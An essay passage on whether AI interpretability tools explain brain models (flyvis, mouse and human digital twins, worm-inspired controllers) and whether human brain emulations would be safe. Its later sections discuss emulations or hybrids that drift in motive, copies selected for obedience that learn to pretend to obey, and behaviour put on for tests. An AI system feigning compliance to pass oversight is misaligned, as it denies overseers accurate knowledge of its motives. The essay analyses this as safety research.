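Dhawan predicted that silencing T4 and T5, the fly's motion-detecting cells, would make the behaviour collapse in all 50 published versions of flyvis. When Dhawan silenced the cells and ran the eight clips again, 40 versions gave their normal answer on at most two clips, eight versions on three or four, and two versions on six.

The 40 collapses are weaker evidence than they seem. The decoder, which estimates motion from the activity of flyvis, takes input from 34 cell types, and silencing T4 and T5 cuts off eight of them. The behaviour could fail because the circuit needs these cells or only because the decoder has lost nearly a quarter of its inputs.

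A second experiment avoided the decoder by measuring T4 and T5 directly. Dhawan kept T4 and T5 along with the photoreceptors and the first relay cells, 21 types in all, and switched off nearly everything else. A search program then added cell types one at a time until at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes again preferred nearly the same direction as in the full model and were at least half as selective. The search succeeded within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 versions, typically after seven, and failed in the other 25.

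The cell type Mi1 was in all 25 successful circuits, and TmY15 was in 23. Mi1 belongs to the motion pathway that biologists have worked out from experiments, but TmY15 does not. The 32 cell types of the known pathway passed the tuning test by themselves in only 4 versions. That was still much better than chance, since random sets of the same size hardly ever preserved the tuning of even one subtype.

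The test was lenient because it set no upper limit on how strongly the cells responded. When Dhawan checked whether responses in six of the successful circuits stayed between half and twice their normal size, only two circuits passed. A small circuit can therefore keep a cell's preferred direction while getting the strength of its response quite wrong.

### Does an explanation of the model explain the fly?

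The tuning test compared each circuit with the full model it came from, not with a real fly. The 50 versions of the model give 400 preferred directions that can be compared with those of real T4 and T5 cells. Only 190 were within 45 degrees of the real direction, and about 100 would be expected by chance. If a version's cells prefer the wrong direction, a circuit that passes the test explains an error in the model.

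Choosing the model with the best score on the training task does not reliably solve this problem. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained sets of these models under conditions meant to be identical. Each set did about equally well at the task, but the group of models with the lowest error did not reliably have the fly's tuning. Tiny changes in the scores could also change the groups' ranking. This is unsurprising, since the published models with the right and the wrong tuning also had nearly identical errors.

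Dhawan found a weak link between score and realism in the published versions. Among the ten best-scoring models, 51 of 80 preferred directions were close to the fly's, compared with 190 of 400 overall. Even the best models were therefore wrong about more than a third of the cells.

Behaviour was no better as a guide. Flies turn in response to a certain stationary pattern of gradual shading as though it were moving, and this response depends on T4 and T5. Only 3 of the 50 models gave the right direction for the pattern, and only a different 3 did for its mirror image. In another illusion, a pattern seems to reverse direction when its light and dark parts swap. Many flyvis models behaved like flies at some speeds in this test, but so did ordinary image networks that Dhawan trained on the same task without any fly wiring. The comparison is imperfect, because the two kinds of network differ in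 more than their wiring and nobody recorded exactly which clips the published flyvis models were trained on. Even so, a shared illusion cannot show that a model uses the fly's mechanism.

Recordings are the obvious way to choose between models. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University found mismatches between predictions from the wiring and the responses of real cells. A researcher should therefore discard the models that contradict the recordings before looking for the circuits that the remaining models share.

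An explanation of flyvis still has an advantage over an explanation of a language model, because the parts of flyvis correspond to named cells in an animal. If TmY15 helps to produce motion tuning in nearly every successful circuit, the AI tools have supplied a good hypothesis, which an experimenter can test by silencing TmY15 in a living fly and measuring T4. Dhawan tested only one kind of model, mostly with regular stripes, so nobody knows whether the tools would do as well on a model of a whole brain.

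Researchers have also tried to infer a circuit from its activity. *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* describes a network trained on simulated recordings from a flyvis model with 13,741 neurons and 434,122 connections. The trained network recovered the model's connections and the equations that governed its neurons, and correctly predicted the effects of removing connections. The researchers could check these results because they already knew the flyvis model's connections and equations. Real recordings contain more kinds of noise, miss many neurons, and come from cells whose equations nobody knows exactly.

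### Digital twins of the mouse visual cortex

For mice, researchers have taken a different approach that doesn't require a wiring diagram. They build what neuroscientists call digital twins, which are networks trained on neural recordings to predict how particular neurons will respond.

Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, built by Andreas Tolias and colleagues. They recorded neurons while mice watched film clips, then trained a network to predict each neuron's activity from the picture on the screen. According to SciTechDaily, they chose action films because these were close enough to what a moving mouse would see. After training, the twin could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and images. The Debrief's *The "Holy Grail" of Neuroscience?* reports that the twin also predicted the neurons' anatomical types and aspects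 of their connections, although its training data included no anatomy.

The team's later models are much larger. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes networks with about a billion trained values that take in neural activity, images and the animal's behaviour.

Tolias says in the Stanford Medicine article that a twin is useful because an experimenter can show it millions of images overnight, pick the few that should excite a neuron most, and try only those on the mouse. A twin can be accurate without containing the cortex's circuit. In a typical design, a shared network analyses the image, and each mouse neuron is a separate output of that network. If an experimenter deletes neuron A from such a twin, neuron B responds exactly as before, even if A drives B in the mouse. By the definitions used for emulation, a twin is therefore a simulation, one that outputs the activity of neurons instead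 of behaviour.

That makes a twin a poor place to look for a circuit, but it could still help show what each neuron responds to. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) tried this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude. They applied it to POYO+, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. POYO+ does the reverse of a digital twin, using neural activity to infer what the mouse was seeing or doing.

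In the task Freeman and colleagues studied, the mouse watched stripes drifting in one of eight directions at one of five flicker rates. POYO+ summarises the recording in 64 numbers just before it produces its output. The autoencoder expanded these to 192 and, in the best version, kept only the 20 largest at any moment.

| | POYO+ | With the autoencoder | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the direction | about 45% | over 40% | 12.5% |
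| Identifying the flicker speed | about 45% | over 40% | 20% |
| Share of the 40 kinds of stripes that activate a typical unit | 90% | 40% | – |

The units became more selective, with a small loss of accuracy. A typical unit responded to 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and speed instead of 36. Many units also responded mainly to one of two genetic types of neuron, although nobody had trained POYO+ to tell them apart. When Freeman and colleagues switched off the units associated with a property, POYO+ became worse at processing that property, so the units affect its answers.

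This shows that the method transfers from text to neural recordings, but it taught neuroscientists little new about mice. They have known for decades that cells in the visual cortex prefer particular orientations, and Freeman and colleagues chose this area partly because it is so well understood. Freeman and colleagues also used the model's own answers to match the units to directions and speeds. Because the units sit one step before those answers, we would expect them to contain some of that information. A more informative test would be to find a feature that nobody expected and then look for it in a mouse.

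### A digital twin of the human brain

On 2 November 2026 Stanford announced a much more ambitious digital twin project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, about 140 hours each, and to train a single model on them. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford would not disclose the amount.

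Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten series of experiments, each adding a different kind of mental activity. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, judge what they remember, and describe what they experienced. They do this in two kinds of scanner, one after the other. A powerful MRI machine shows where brain activity occurs, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, shows how the activity changes from moment to moment.

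Neither method comes close to resolving single neurons, so the twin will model how large groups of neurons behave together. It could still be valuable in medicine, for example by predicting how a particular patient's brain would respond to treatment, which is one of the project's stated aims.

But the twin would not be a copy of anyone's mind. Even if it accurately predicted a volunteer's reaction to a film, it could not, like the language model trained on a diary, learn a memory that never influenced its training data.

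Stanford is one of several groups betting on this approach. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Neuralink and others have also released or begun large predictive models of human or mouse brains this year, and that teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on them. In the same month, Bing Wen Brunton, whose team put a worm's brain in a fly's body, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault published a debate on whether such models will explain the brain or only predict it.

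### Has one black box replaced another?

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks AI models will not explain the brain until people understand the models themselves. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she told The Brown Daily Herald in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). She and Thomas Serre ask in *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) whether large AI models will transform brain science.

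Chirimuuta argues that greater accuracy in neuroscience no longer brings greater understanding. On this view, the equations inside a trained network would have too many terms for a person to follow even if somebody wrote them all out, so better interpretability tools would not help much.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand the brain. They accept that accurate models are often harder to follow, but neuroscientists use a model only as a means to understand something else, such as vision or memory. Somebody understands vision to the extent that they can predict it roughly without a full calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and say how to change it. A complicated model can improve all three abilities if researchers put enough work into interpreting it and combine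 the results with what they know from other experiments.

A study of monkeys supports them. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues first trained large networks to predict how neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system, respond to photographs (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2026). These networks beat competing models by more than 30%. The researchers then compressed them to about a thousandth of their size, with the predictions largely intact, and used the small models to explain what the neurons respond to. The small models all began by picking out edges and colours, then combined them in different ways, and some of the neurons turned out to detect dots. A person can understand that a neuron detects dots, use this to predict how it will respond to a new picture, and test the prediction.

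People can also learn something from a model before anyone has explained how it works. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that networks trained on data from several animals can predict neural activity in others, and this success suggests that the animals' brains share common patterns.

However, Crook and Kästner's reply works only if the model has learned something that is true of the brain, and good predictions do not guarantee that. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to report the forces on the planets, the results implied a different law of gravity for each part of the data. The network had learned many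 rules of thumb instead of a general law, so even perfect interpretability tools would have revealed only those rules and not Newton's law.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) conclude more generally that interpretability is about the model, not the world. They cite mixed results from biology. In networks trained on protein sequences, sparse autoencoders found real features of proteins, such as the sites where other molecules attach. In networks trained on gene activity, a similar search found genes that tend to be active together, not genes that control one another.

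Researchers therefore need to know whether a model works as the brain does before they devote years to interpreting it. The usual test compares the model's predictions with recordings of brain activity. For example, Brain-Score, described in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, is a public ranking of models by how well they predict neural responses. A team at York University in Canada also ran the test in reverse, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*. They used 1,320 images of objects and 300 altered versions to test whether recordings from a primate's brain could predict the activity inside image-recognition networks.

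The networks predicted the neurons' activity fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' features. Neurons from two different brains did not show this imbalance. This is probably because the networks contain some features that resemble the brain's and many that do not, and the usual test rewards the first kind without penalising the second. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that such models could mislead neuroscientists unless there are tools to show which features correspond to real brain activity. The features that matched the brain also predicted behaviour better, so testing whether neurons can predict a feature can help people decide which parts of a model are worth explaining.

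Pavlick is therefore right about a model that nobody has examined, but not about every model. A trained network can help explain a brain if researchers can simplify the network and the simpler version still predicts the results of new experiments on the animal. The V4 networks meet the first condition and part of the second. Flyvis meets both for some cell types. The large twins of mouse and human brains have yet to meet either.

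### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

Small networks taken from brains might be easier to explain than large ones. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues presented a network of 19 neurons and 253 synapses that kept a car in its lane. They based the design, which they called a neural circuit policy, on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Their paper, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, used "auditable" to mean that people could inspect how the network reached its decisions.

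The car's network follows the worm's general plan, but none of its neurons corresponds to a particular cell in the worm. Signals pass from sensory neurons through two intermediate layers to a motor neuron, as in many of the worm's reflexes, and the equations imitate neurons that do not spike. The designers' program chose the connections at random within this plan, and training set their strengths.

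The 19 neurons also receive only 32 numbers for each camera picture, produced by an ordinary image network with tens of thousands of trained values. Lechner and colleagues could plot each neuron's activity along a stretch of road and see which neurons were active in left or right bends. They also mapped which parts of the picture affected the steering. But if the car followed a shadow as if it were the edge of the road, the cause would probably be in the image network, which is no more biological or readable than other image networks.

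The other part is readable mostly because it is small. Any network of 19 units would have the same advantage, whether or not it had anything to do with worms. Nineteen neurons have 2^19, or 524,288, possible combinations of working and silenced cells, and a computer could try all of them in six days at one second per test. The 65 cell types of flyvis have 2^65 combinations, which would take about a trillion years at the same speed.

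Other evidence also suggests that size and sparse connections matter more than biological wiring for finding small circuits. The wiring of flyvis is far closer to a real animal's than the car's is, yet Dhawan's search found a small circuit in only half of the versions of flyvis. OpenAI's sparse language models have no biological wiring, and their circuits are much smaller than those of ordinary networks. Biological wiring may help a network perform well, as the walking network FlyGM suggests, but *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* describes the evidence for this as mixed.

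The best-known later test of the worm-inspired designs also measured performance. In 2023 Hasani and other members of the group trained networks of a related type to fly a drone towards a target in a forest. When tested in other seasons and surroundings, these networks did better than several standard ones. This robustness is useful in a controller, but it doesn't show that anyone understands how the networks work.

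Researchers could test auditability directly by giving inspectors two 19-unit controllers that drive equally well, one with the worm-inspired design and the other with ordinary units and equally sparse random connections. The inspectors would have to predict when each controller would fail, without knowing which was which. If their predictions were equally good for both, there would be no reason to credit the worm-inspired design with making the network easier to understand.

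## Does a human origin make an emulation safer if nobody can read it?

A human origin makes an emulation safer only if the copy keeps the original person's motives. An accurate copy of a kind and sensible person would probably be kind and sensible too, even if nobody could explain its circuits. But a copy with small errors, or with parts that were trained instead of measured, could sound like the original at first and behave quite differently later, so talking to it might not reveal the problem.

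### Why a copied person might be trustworthy

People rely on each other without knowing anything about each other's neurons. They ask for reasons, remember how others have behaved, and notice when people contradict themselves. Supporters of emulation expect these methods to work on a copied person too. They are less confident about an AI system built from scratch, because its motives come from training and may not resemble any person's.

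In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a researcher known as davidad discussed a plan to upload people before 2040, given unlimited funding. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also took part. The organiser saw the plan as a way to speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The project would copy human researchers and run the copies faster, and there might be a better guarantee that the copies had good motives than that a language model did.

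Sandberg argued that people know roughly how human minds work, or can at least recognise the signs that one has gone seriously wrong. A badly behaved emulation would therefore usually fail in familiar ways, such as overconfidence or jealousy, which its colleagues could recognise and prepare for.

This applies only if the copy is human-like and not "humanish", Sandberg's word for a system that behaves like a person but works differently. Sandberg expected experiments to show which kind a project had made by checking whether the copy's responses have the same causes as a living brain's. That requires some knowledge of the causes in both, so even this optimistic case needs more evidence than conversation can provide. Sandberg also guessed that the simplest way to fake many human features is to be human. Language models are a partial counterexample, because they imitate human conversation in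 great detail without being organised like a brain.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect accurate copies of brains without a theory of the mind (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, 2023). Evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so Hanson expects the physical quantities that carry signals to be well insulated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Artificial ears and eyes already work without copying that chemistry, but they only deliver signals to a brain that can learn to use them, while a copied brain has to do the learning itself.

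Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that an unreadable emulation could be safer than a readable one. Suppose somebody had a file that ran as a particular clever, kind adult, and almost any change to the file broke it. The owner could run many copies but could not turn them into anything else. If people understood the emulation, they could try giving it ten times as many cortical neurons, or replacing its human drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes would welcome the unreadable file but does not believe anyone can make one, because he thinks builders would have to understand the brain to get the emulation to work.

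### Small errors in the copy

Small chemical changes can alter a person's mind while leaving nearly all the wiring in place. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and common antidepressants change how people process emotions. Yet some patients who lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery can still think and speak. A copy might therefore survive the loss of many neurons but go badly wrong if all its synapses followed a slightly incorrect rule. Critics of emulation worry that such a copy would be like a person who is permanently drunk or insane.

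Antidepressants change brain chemistry, and millions of people take them and remain reliable, so a small chemical error in an emulation would not necessarily make it dangerous. But doctors know what antidepressants do because so many people have taken them. A modeller's error might not resemble the effect of any drug, and it could put the emulated brain into a state that no living brain can reach.

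Some errors would also escape a short test. Byrnes's example is taste aversion. People come to dislike a new food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, but not if the sickness starts within a few minutes or after a few days. A 2015 study found two molecular changes in the cortex that may explain the delay. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. A modeller who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would leave both out.

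An emulation could manage without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that other slow processes matter more, such as whatever makes it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago than to one from yesterday. An emulation without these processes could pass an interview and still be a poor scientist.

### Circumstances that no human has faced

Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no person has experienced. It would know that the original had died during scanning and that its owners could pause, duplicate or edit it. It might also think several times faster than the people it talked to. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT, asks what would make such a life satisfying or give it a sense of purpose.

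A person's past behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act under these conditions, since they may never have abused great power only because they never had it. Copying also multiplies mistakes, because ten copies of one person are likely to make the same error. A committee of ten people can correct one member's error partly because the other nine think differently.

Safety also depends on who is emulated. A commenter on the dialogue predicted that anybody willing to die for an upload would be very unusual and possibly a dangerous fanatic. Others replied that astronauts and mountaineers also accept great risks, and that people with a terminal illness might volunteer. A project would therefore probably find volunteers, but it would still have to choose among them carefully.

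Critics also point out that developers can already see more of a language model's internal states than anyone can see of a living person's, and that they put far more effort into shaping and testing the model. The difference in access to internal states would be smaller for an emulation, because it is also software.

### When part of the copy comes from training

Modellers often fill in missing measurements by training the model, and some critics think this makes emulation research harmful by default.

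1. Researchers will learn to copy some parts of the brain long before others, so they will have working fragments before they have a working person.
2. To get more out of a fragment, somebody will train a network to replace the missing parts.
3. It is much easier to reward a network for being useful than for working as a human brain does, so training adds abilities faster than it adds human motives.
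4. AI companies can use the same fragments and methods, and they do not need the result to be human.

On this view, research that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem makes AI more capable but doesn't produce the trustworthy person who was supposed to justify the research.

The claim about training has some support from the fly vision models of Lappalainen and colleagues, which did their task about equally well even when some cells preferred the wrong direction of motion. The claim about AI companies is more speculative, since brain research seems to have contributed little to recent AI. The critics answer that researchers have not yet copied enough of a brain for it to matter. Their argument also requires that brains can do something valuable that AI systems still cannot. If that is false, the fragments are less dangerous, but a complete emulation would also be less useful.

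A hybrid can keep a person's abilities while its motives drift. Suppose a hybrid matches a particular person over any 30 seconds. Each time either takes a risky shortcut and gets away with it, their reluctance to take the next one falls by 0.1%. A night's sleep restores the person's reluctance, but the hybrid's learning rule came from training and has no such recovery. If both take 100 such shortcuts a day, their reluctance changes as follows (the numbers are invented).

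| Time | Person's reluctance | Hybrid's reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| After one shortcut | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| End of the first day | 90% | 90% |
| End of the 30th day | 90% | 5% |

Someone testing both throughout the first day would find no difference. After a month, the hybrid would still have the person's knowledge, voice and skills, but almost none of their caution. Similarly, the two learning rules that Asis compared in a simulated fly produced nearly the same behaviour at first but different behaviour later.

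One remedy is to stop the copy from learning, or to restart it often from the same saved state. Davidad expected uploads made by any known process to be unable to learn or form memories anyway. Commenters on the dialogue discussed whether a frozen copy of a mathematics olympiad winner, scanned just before the exam, would still do well. It might, because the months of practice came before the scan. But a frozen copy of a leading physicist could not spend a year developing a new theory.

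Frozen copies remember nothing after each task, so a team of them could do such work only if somebody could divide it into short enough pieces. Davidad was very unsure whether this is possible. He had stopped pursuing uploading, partly because he doubted that even uploads that could learn would be enough to avert disaster from AI. Language models can already do many tasks that require no lasting learning, so the main reason to prefer a frozen copy would be its motives.

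Other projects would train nearly everything. The participants in the dialogue considered a large network that learns to predict brain activity the way a language model learns to predict text. Thiergart worried that it might match a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant shared the worry but thought brain activity would be somewhat better to imitate than words, because it is closer to the process that produces the words.

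A copy built entirely from correct measurements would not have this problem. Its behaviour in a new situation would follow from its parts, just as the original's did, and would not depend on whether a pattern learned from old recordings still held. Each trained part makes this less certain, especially if it affects how the copy learns or what it wants.

### Can a wiring map improve safety without revealing how brains learn?

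Byrnes agrees that a project close to a working human emulation would already have produced dangerous knowledge, but he still wants researchers to map a human connectome. He separates mapping from emulation because he thinks the parts of the brain that learn are different from the parts that supply motives. In his theory, the cortex and several other regions run powerful, general learning procedures, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives that make pain unpleasant and food attractive and lead people to care about each other.

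A wiring map would help much more with understanding the drives than with understanding how the brain learns. The synapses in an adult's cortex mostly reflect what that individual has learned. They resemble the weights of a trained network, which reveal little about the program that trained it. Neuroscientists have also studied small pieces of cortex for decades, so a map of the rest might add little.

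The hypothalamus and brainstem contain perhaps a few thousand groups of neurons with different functions. Laboratories carefully study about ten new groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries. A map could help laboratories choose which to study first.

Somebody who knew how the cortex learns could build more capable AI, whereas somebody who knew how the brain produces compassion could try to build AI with a similar motive. Byrnes therefore hopes that researchers will understand the brain's drives long before they understand how it learns. The order matters for emulation too, because if modellers copied the cortex correctly but got the hypothalamus wrong, the copy could be as clever as the original without the motives that made the original safe.

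In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a $150 million programme of this kind. Over five years it would map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so differences between the maps might show which circuits produce social behaviour. The budget depends on new microscopes and software bringing the cost down to about $30 million per brain, but nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain. Marblestone and Payne have a stake in the proposal, since one leads E11 Bio and the other co-founded its parent organisation.

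Wiring alone may be a poor guide to the hypothalamus, however. While a mother nurses, neurons there that make the hormone oxytocin fire in bursts together every few minutes, which makes milk flow. Byrnes says researchers worked for decades to explain this, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions synchronise the cells. In their model, the cells release oxytocin and other signalling molecules from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these molecules spread through the tissue. A wiring diagram would not show this, so a map meant to explain drives also needs labels for signalling molecules and their receptors, which Byrnes wants too.

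Critics of emulation research reply that even a published mouse map could help someone build a mouse-like learning system and enlarge it, and that nobody can reliably predict which results are safe to publish. Byrnes accepts a small risk of this kind because he thinks the map would teach people a lot about motives. He is probably right that wiring alone reveals little about learning, although it helped explain how one circuit in the elephantnose fish learns.

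### Changing a mind that nobody can read

The owner of an emulation might want to edit it to correct a copying error or make it more capable. Someone who understands a mechanism can often predict the side effects of an edit, because they know what else depends on the part they are changing.

Suppose an emulation is too anxious to work, and its owner weakens a group of neurons that are active whenever it is anxious. If these neurons only produce the unpleasant feeling, the edit works. If the emulation also uses them to recognise danger, the edit makes it reckless. If they help to decide which events are worth remembering, it becomes forgetful. An owner who knows only that the neurons are active during anxiety cannot predict which of these will happen. Anthropic had the same problem when blocking Claude Mythos's features for security risks made the model more aggressive.

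The owner could edit a spare copy of the emulation, watch what happens, and delete it if the result is bad, although this would be hard to justify if emulations can suffer. Doctors have never been able to test treatments on a copy of the patient. But some effects take months to appear, and edits can interact. Twenty edits that are harmless separately can be combined in more than a million ways (2^20), too many to test each one for months. Experience with living people would also be less useful for larger changes, because no person has ever had ten times the usual number of cortical neurons.

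An owner could also tamper with an emulation without being able to read it. Strengthening every synapse that uses a particular transmitter could imitate a drug, and restoring yesterday's backup would erase a day's memories. The owner could also use selection, as breeders did when they made dogs tamer than wolves without knowing anything about genes or neurons. They could give a thousand copies slightly different experiences, keep the most obedient one, duplicate it and repeat. Since the owner would judge obedience by behaviour, this could also favour copies that were good at pretending to obey.

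### Familiarity, testing and explanation

Trusting an emulation means relying on it without checking everything it does. People might trust one because it seems familiar, because it has passed tests, or because they can explain how it works. Familiarity, testing and explanation can each reveal different faults.

| Reason for trust | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Missing shared memories, odd speech, obvious changes of character | Slow drift, hidden motives, behaviour in situations the friends never saw |
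| Behavioural testing | Failures in situations that testers think of and can stage | Rare or slow failures, and good behaviour put on for the test |
| Mechanistic explanation | Right behaviour with the wrong causes, and likely side effects of an edit | Anything the explanation leaves out, and faults that the original person had too |

Friends and relatives would be good at noticing that a copy had forgotten a holiday or lost its sense of humour. But people could also feel that they knew a language model trained on a dead friend's diary. When a voice is familiar, it is easy to assume that whatever produces it is familiar too. This assumption is usually reasonable between living people, because they have similar brains, so kindness in one person probably has much the same causes as in another. Marblestone and Payne mention an exception, a sociopath who acts cooperatively without caring about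 anyone. The assumption would be weaker still for a hybrid, because part of its brain would not be human.

Unlike a person, an emulation could be run through thousands of situations from the same saved state, so that it never remembers an earlier test. Testers could still miss rare failures. If a copy behaves badly in one situation in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests (0.9999^1,000). Testers would also need to compare the copy's behavior with the original's, but the scan kills the original. A careful project would therefore record the volunteer's decisions for months before the scan and run the copy for at least as long.

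A partial explanation of a mind can be useful. In the example of the hybrid that lost its caution, behaviour looked normal for the whole first day. An investigator who knew that sleep should restore certain synapses could have checked them the next morning and found the fault before work began. But nobody currently knows which synapses to check or how they recover in living people. The check would also show only whether the copy differed from the original, so an accurate copy of a volunteer who could not be trusted with power would pass.
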